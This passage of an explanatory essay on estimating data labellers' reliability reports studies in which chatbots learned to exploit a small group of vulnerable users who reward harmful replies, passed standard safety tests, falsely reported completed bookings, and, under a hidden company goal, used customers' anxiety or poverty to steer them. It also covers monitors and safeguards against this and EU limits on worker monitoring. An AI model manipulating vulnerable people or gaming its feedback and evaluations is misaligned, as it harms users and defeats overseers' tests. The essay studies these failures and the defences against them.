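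In one test, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful responses. Each user had a short background description, which for the susceptible users implied that they were easily led or depended heavily on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot behaved badly towards these users and appropriately towards nearly everyone else. Other differences in the descriptions also worked as cues, so the effect didn't depend on describing the susceptible users as gullible.

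Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores were no different from its scores before training. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it also led to subtler harmful behaviour. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that a booking had gone through and instead steered users away from booking.

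The simulation shows that a common kind of training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of people who give poor feedback. It doesn't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic for most people, but argue that the result matters even if only a small minority would give it.

Paid labellers are usually harder to target because the chatbot generally knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on labellers on average. A reliability model could remove this protection if its estimates reached the chatbot, because they would show which labellers are most likely to let a flawed answer through, and at what hours.

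Later work has looked at chatbots instructed to persuade, rather than at what chatbots learn from feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant. They recorded which of two options each model recommended without instructions, then secretly told it to promote the other one. In each matched pair of customer messages, one mentioned a difficulty and the other stated the opposite, such as "I feel very anxious" and "I feel calm".

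In tests by Jiang and colleagues, 12 of the 15 models used a customer's distress or lack of money to support the hidden goal. Across the nine open models, such replies became more common under the hidden goal. The increase was 6.7 percentage points larger with anxious customers than with calm ones, and 10.4 points larger with customers short of money than with those who weren't. But models were less likely to exploit customers who said they knew little about the subject than those who said they understood it. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. Current chatbots can therefore adapt their pressure to a person's stated condition, though they don't always do so. The customers were scripted, and the tests didn't cover tiredness.

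Even real people's approval may not reveal the problem. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbot advisers with a hidden objective increased participants' odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but acknowledges that it carries the same danger. A system that models someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could work out which appeals that person finds hardest to resist, and could gradually change what they want. Estimates of the hours when a labeller's judgement is weak are a narrow version of such a profile.

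### Safeguards and their limits

The most important safeguard against exploitation is to give the chatbot no access to the reliability model. The developer can use the reliability model to fit the reward model, then train the chatbot only on the scores r, with neither the reward model nor the chatbot taking the labeller's state as an input. In the example with the flawed answer, this puts the chatbot back in the first row of the table, where accuracy gets the most approval.

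This works less well when labellers write to the chatbot themselves. Short messages, typing errors or a remark about the time can reveal that someone is tired. Williams and colleagues call such conversations the main exception to their point about paid labellers. Ordinary users reveal even more, especially to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

A developer could check for this by adapting the matched messages that Jiang and colleagues used. The developer could send the same request twice, once with "it's 3 a.m. and I can't think straight" and once with "I'm rested and have plenty of time". A shorter answer to the tired person might be considerate, but a different recommendation or a missing warning would be a reason to investigate. Fixed tests like this matter because a monitor trained on other cases may not be enough. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell exploitative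 replies from ordinary sales talk. The detectors classified 79% of the replies correctly overall, but they did worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training data.

Query times should also come from a process whose objective doesn't depend on how highly the answers are rated. A simple option is to draw them at random before the chatbot writes its answers. This prevents the chatbot from timing queries for when people are tired, but gives up the benefit of asking people when they are alert. Developers could keep some of that benefit with a separate scheduler that has access to the fatigue estimates but not the answers or the rewards, and is designed only to obtain careful judgements.

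#### Protecting the labels

Limiting the weights reduces the damage a wrong reliability estimate can do. With a cap of 2.2, for example, no vote counts for more than one with a reliability of 0.90. A floor above zero would keep dissenters from losing all their influence. But if the cap is so low that nearly everyone reaches it, the weighted vote becomes a simple majority vote again, as happened in Beskorovainyi's simulation with three votes per item.

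Beskorovainyi proposes a lower cap for the classifier and a fixed share of items that only people label, but he hasn't tested either. Neither measure would repair scores that are already wrong. In the sarcasm example, if the developer removed the classifier's vote but kept the other two weights, the tired labeller would outvote the rested one 2.5 to 1.6, and only 30% of sarcastic comments would get the right label.

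Gold items can correct the scores if they include the kinds of item that tend to be mislabelled. If all the gold items were ordinary comments, the classifier would score 100%, the rested labeller 95% and the tired one 90%. With just 20 sarcastic gold items, the rested labeller would get about 19 right, the tired one about six and the classifier none. A developer who doesn't know about the sarcasm problem can find candidates among the items people disagreed on, and ask experts to label them without seeing the classifier's answer. Choosing gold items because everyone agreed on them would hide the problem.

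Preference comparisons have no right answer, but the developer can compare each group's share of the weight with its share of the labels. If labellers in Nairobi supplied 20% of the labels but get 11% of the weight, the developer has reason to ask some of them to repeat comparisons and explain their choices, though the gap doesn't prove that the weights are wrong. If the labellers stand by their choices, the developer has found a difference in preferences, and giving them less weight would be a decision about whose preferences count.

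Mou and colleagues warn that when a model rates an expert as unreliable, it takes over more of the cases, which reduces human oversight if the model is wrong. They recommend that experts always be able to override it.

### What reliability records can do to workers

A developer who estimates labellers' reliability by the hour also creates a detailed record of each person's performance. Managers could use it to set pay, assign shifts, or discipline or dismiss people. Mou and colleagues warn that records of an expert's correctness could be repurposed to monitor workers, and recommend using them only to decide who should handle an item.

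An estimate that is good enough for training can still be an unfair basis for employment decisions. Suppose a labeller is right 90% of the time and answers 50 gold items a month, and her manager warns her whenever she scores below 85%, which means eight or more mistakes. She has a 12% chance of making that many in any month through bad luck alone, and a 79% chance of getting at least one undeserved warning over a year. Training combines data from many labellers, so such errors partly cancel out, but a decision to dismiss someone depends on the estimate for that one worker.

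Estimates for particular hours are noisier still, so a manager could find a bad hour for everybody by chance alone.

Labellers who know how the system scores them may also change how they work. Suppose a labeller thinks answer B is better but expects 80% of her colleagues to choose A. If her pay depends on agreement, she has an 80% chance of a good score with A and only 20% with B. If she chooses A, the system collects her guess about other people's opinions instead of her own opinion. She can also leave the page open for another minute if the system treats fast answers as careless, and she may skip a break she needs if it treats long pauses as a sign of tiredness.

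These responses would also make the estimates less accurate. A reliability function fitted before people knew about the scoring describes behaviour they may since have changed. The labels could also become more uniform, which would raise agreement but leave the labels with less information. This is a prediction from the incentives, not a measured effect. Hata and colleagues found that most crowd workers in one group stopped working after they fell below a visible accuracy threshold, which suggests that people at least pay attention to such scores.

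### What EU law allows

Three sets of European Union rules apply to different parts of the problem. The first, the AI Act, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education (Article 5(1)(f)). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban applies only when several conditions are all met, and systems intended for medical or safety reasons are exempt.

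The European Union's *Recital 44* justifies the ban partly by citing doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary over time. It also cites the imbalance of power at work, where inferences about emotions could lead to unfavourable treatment.

The ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover a system that estimates only how tired a labeller is. The European Union's *Recital 18* defines emotion recognition as using biometric data to infer intentions or emotions such as sadness, anger and shame. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and mentions systems that detect fatigue in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. A system that infers a labeller's distress might still meet the definition.

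Whether the ban applies also depends on the source of the data. Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to emotions inferred from data such as facial expressions and voice patterns, and also mention keystrokes. Typing rhythm could therefore bring a system within the ban. The time when someone submitted a label normally wouldn't, because it doesn't measure her body or behaviour in this sense.

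The second set of rules is stricter about psychological states but applies to fewer people. Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, bars digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of the people who work through them. The ban applies even if the data aren't biometric, and it also covers workers' private conversations.

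Mondaq's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms and Individuals Working for Them* adds that platforms can't collect personal data while someone is neither working nor offering to work, and must assess the effects on data protection. A platform therefore couldn't monitor a labeller's sleep between sessions to find out whether 11 p.m. is late for her.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU member states have until 2 December 2026 to pass. In early October 2026, a labeller's protection therefore still depends partly on whether her country has passed its law. The directive covers only platform work done in the EU, so it wouldn't protect the labellers in Nairobi. Someone in the EU who works ordinary shifts for a labelling company may also not be covered if the company isn't a digital labour platform.

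#### Where timestamps fall

The AI Act and the directive set different limits. The table gives a plausible reading of each for common uses of labelling records, but courts and regulators may read them differently.

| Use of the records | AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work | Platform Work Directive's ban on data about psychological state |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating average accuracy by hour for the whole workforce | Outside | Outside, if the averages don't reveal anything about individuals |
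| Estimating one person's accuracy by hours worked | Outside | Probably outside, if the system treats it only as performance |
| Scoring one person's tiredness or inattention from timestamps | Outside | Unclear |
| Inferring distress from timestamps and the prompts someone has seen | Probably outside, because the data aren't biometric | Inside |
| Inferring distress from typing rhythm | Inside, unless the purpose is strictly medical or safety-related | Inside |

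The middle rows are the hardest to classify. Recital 18 treats fatigue as physical, but the directive is worded differently, and mental exhaustion could count as a psychological state under it. A variable's name shouldn't settle the matter either. In the model that combines hours worked with a hidden state, the hidden state x_t tracks whatever makes a person unusually reliable or unreliable today. One developer might call it a correction for performance and another a fatigue score. If managers read a low value as evidence that someone is struggling, it is hard to argue that the value contains no information about that person's psychological state.

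The third set of rules is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts the processing of data that reveal someone's physical or mental health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection of sensitive data also covers facts that someone could infer from other data. An estimate that a labeller makes more mistakes after six hours probably doesn't reveal anything about her health, but months of records that suggest insomnia or depression might, even if the developer only wanted to set vote weights. The developer would then need one of the GDPR's specific exceptions for health data.

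The GDPR also restricts organisations' use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one they collected it for. A company that tells labellers it records times to improve training would therefore struggle to justify using those records to dismiss a labeller. The rule offers less protection if the company lists performance management as a purpose from the start.

These laws also make it harder to test whether strain changes people's preferences. A platform in the EU couldn't simply have software estimate its labellers' distress and compare it with their choices. It could instead record facts about the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using a labeller's recent share of sensitive prompts as a stand-in for exposure. Even this could become a problem if the platform turned exposure into a distress score for each person. A study with volunteers who report their own mood to independent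 researchers would be easier to defend.

### Using the estimates to help workers

A developer can also use knowledge of fatigue to benefit labellers, by timing paid breaks, shortening shifts or moving demanding items to the morning. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that psychological support, fair pay and limits on distressing material may make labels more reliable as well as improving workers' lives. They offer this as a reason for better conditions in addition to the ethical ones. It might persuade a company that sees labelling mainly as an engineering cost.

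The data-quality argument for better working conditions depends on evidence that they improve labels, and experiments on breaks in crowd work haven't found a clear gain in accuracy. A company that adopts breaks only to improve its data could drop them when the data don't improve, even though the ethical case for them would still hold.

Whether a lighter load benefits a labeller depends on how she is paid. Suppose she is paid per item and does 50 items an hour for eight hours. The system detects that she is tiring and sends half the items from her last two hours to someone else. She loses 50 of her 400 items, and so an eighth of her pay, for the same time at work. If she were paid by the hour, the same change would give her an easier end to the day without reducing her pay.

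A developer can plan most of these improvements without a fatigue score for any individual. In the earlier example, 2,000 labels from 50 people were enough to estimate how fast a team tires on average, but 40 labels from one person were too few to estimate how fast that person tires. The team estimate is therefore more accurate and less intrusive, and it is enough to schedule breaks for everyone. Individual estimates could be shown only to the labeller they describe, who could decide for herself when to stop.

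But the average can hide someone who needs help much earlier than her colleagues. The AI Act's exemption for medical and safety purposes leaves some room for systems that look for such people. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive has no similar exemption for data about psychological state, so a platform that automatically detected distress to offer support would still break the rule. It could instead give everyone access to counselling and let them decline upsetting material without giving a reason.

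Protecting workers also conflicts with keeping data that developers can reinterpret later. Developers need times and labeller IDs to reinterpret the data, but a manager could misuse the same records. Replacing names with codes, and giving the key to someone who has no say over pay or dismissal, makes misuse harder while keeping the comparisons possible. This works poorly for small teams. If only three people label at night, their manager can probably identify them from the shift schedule.
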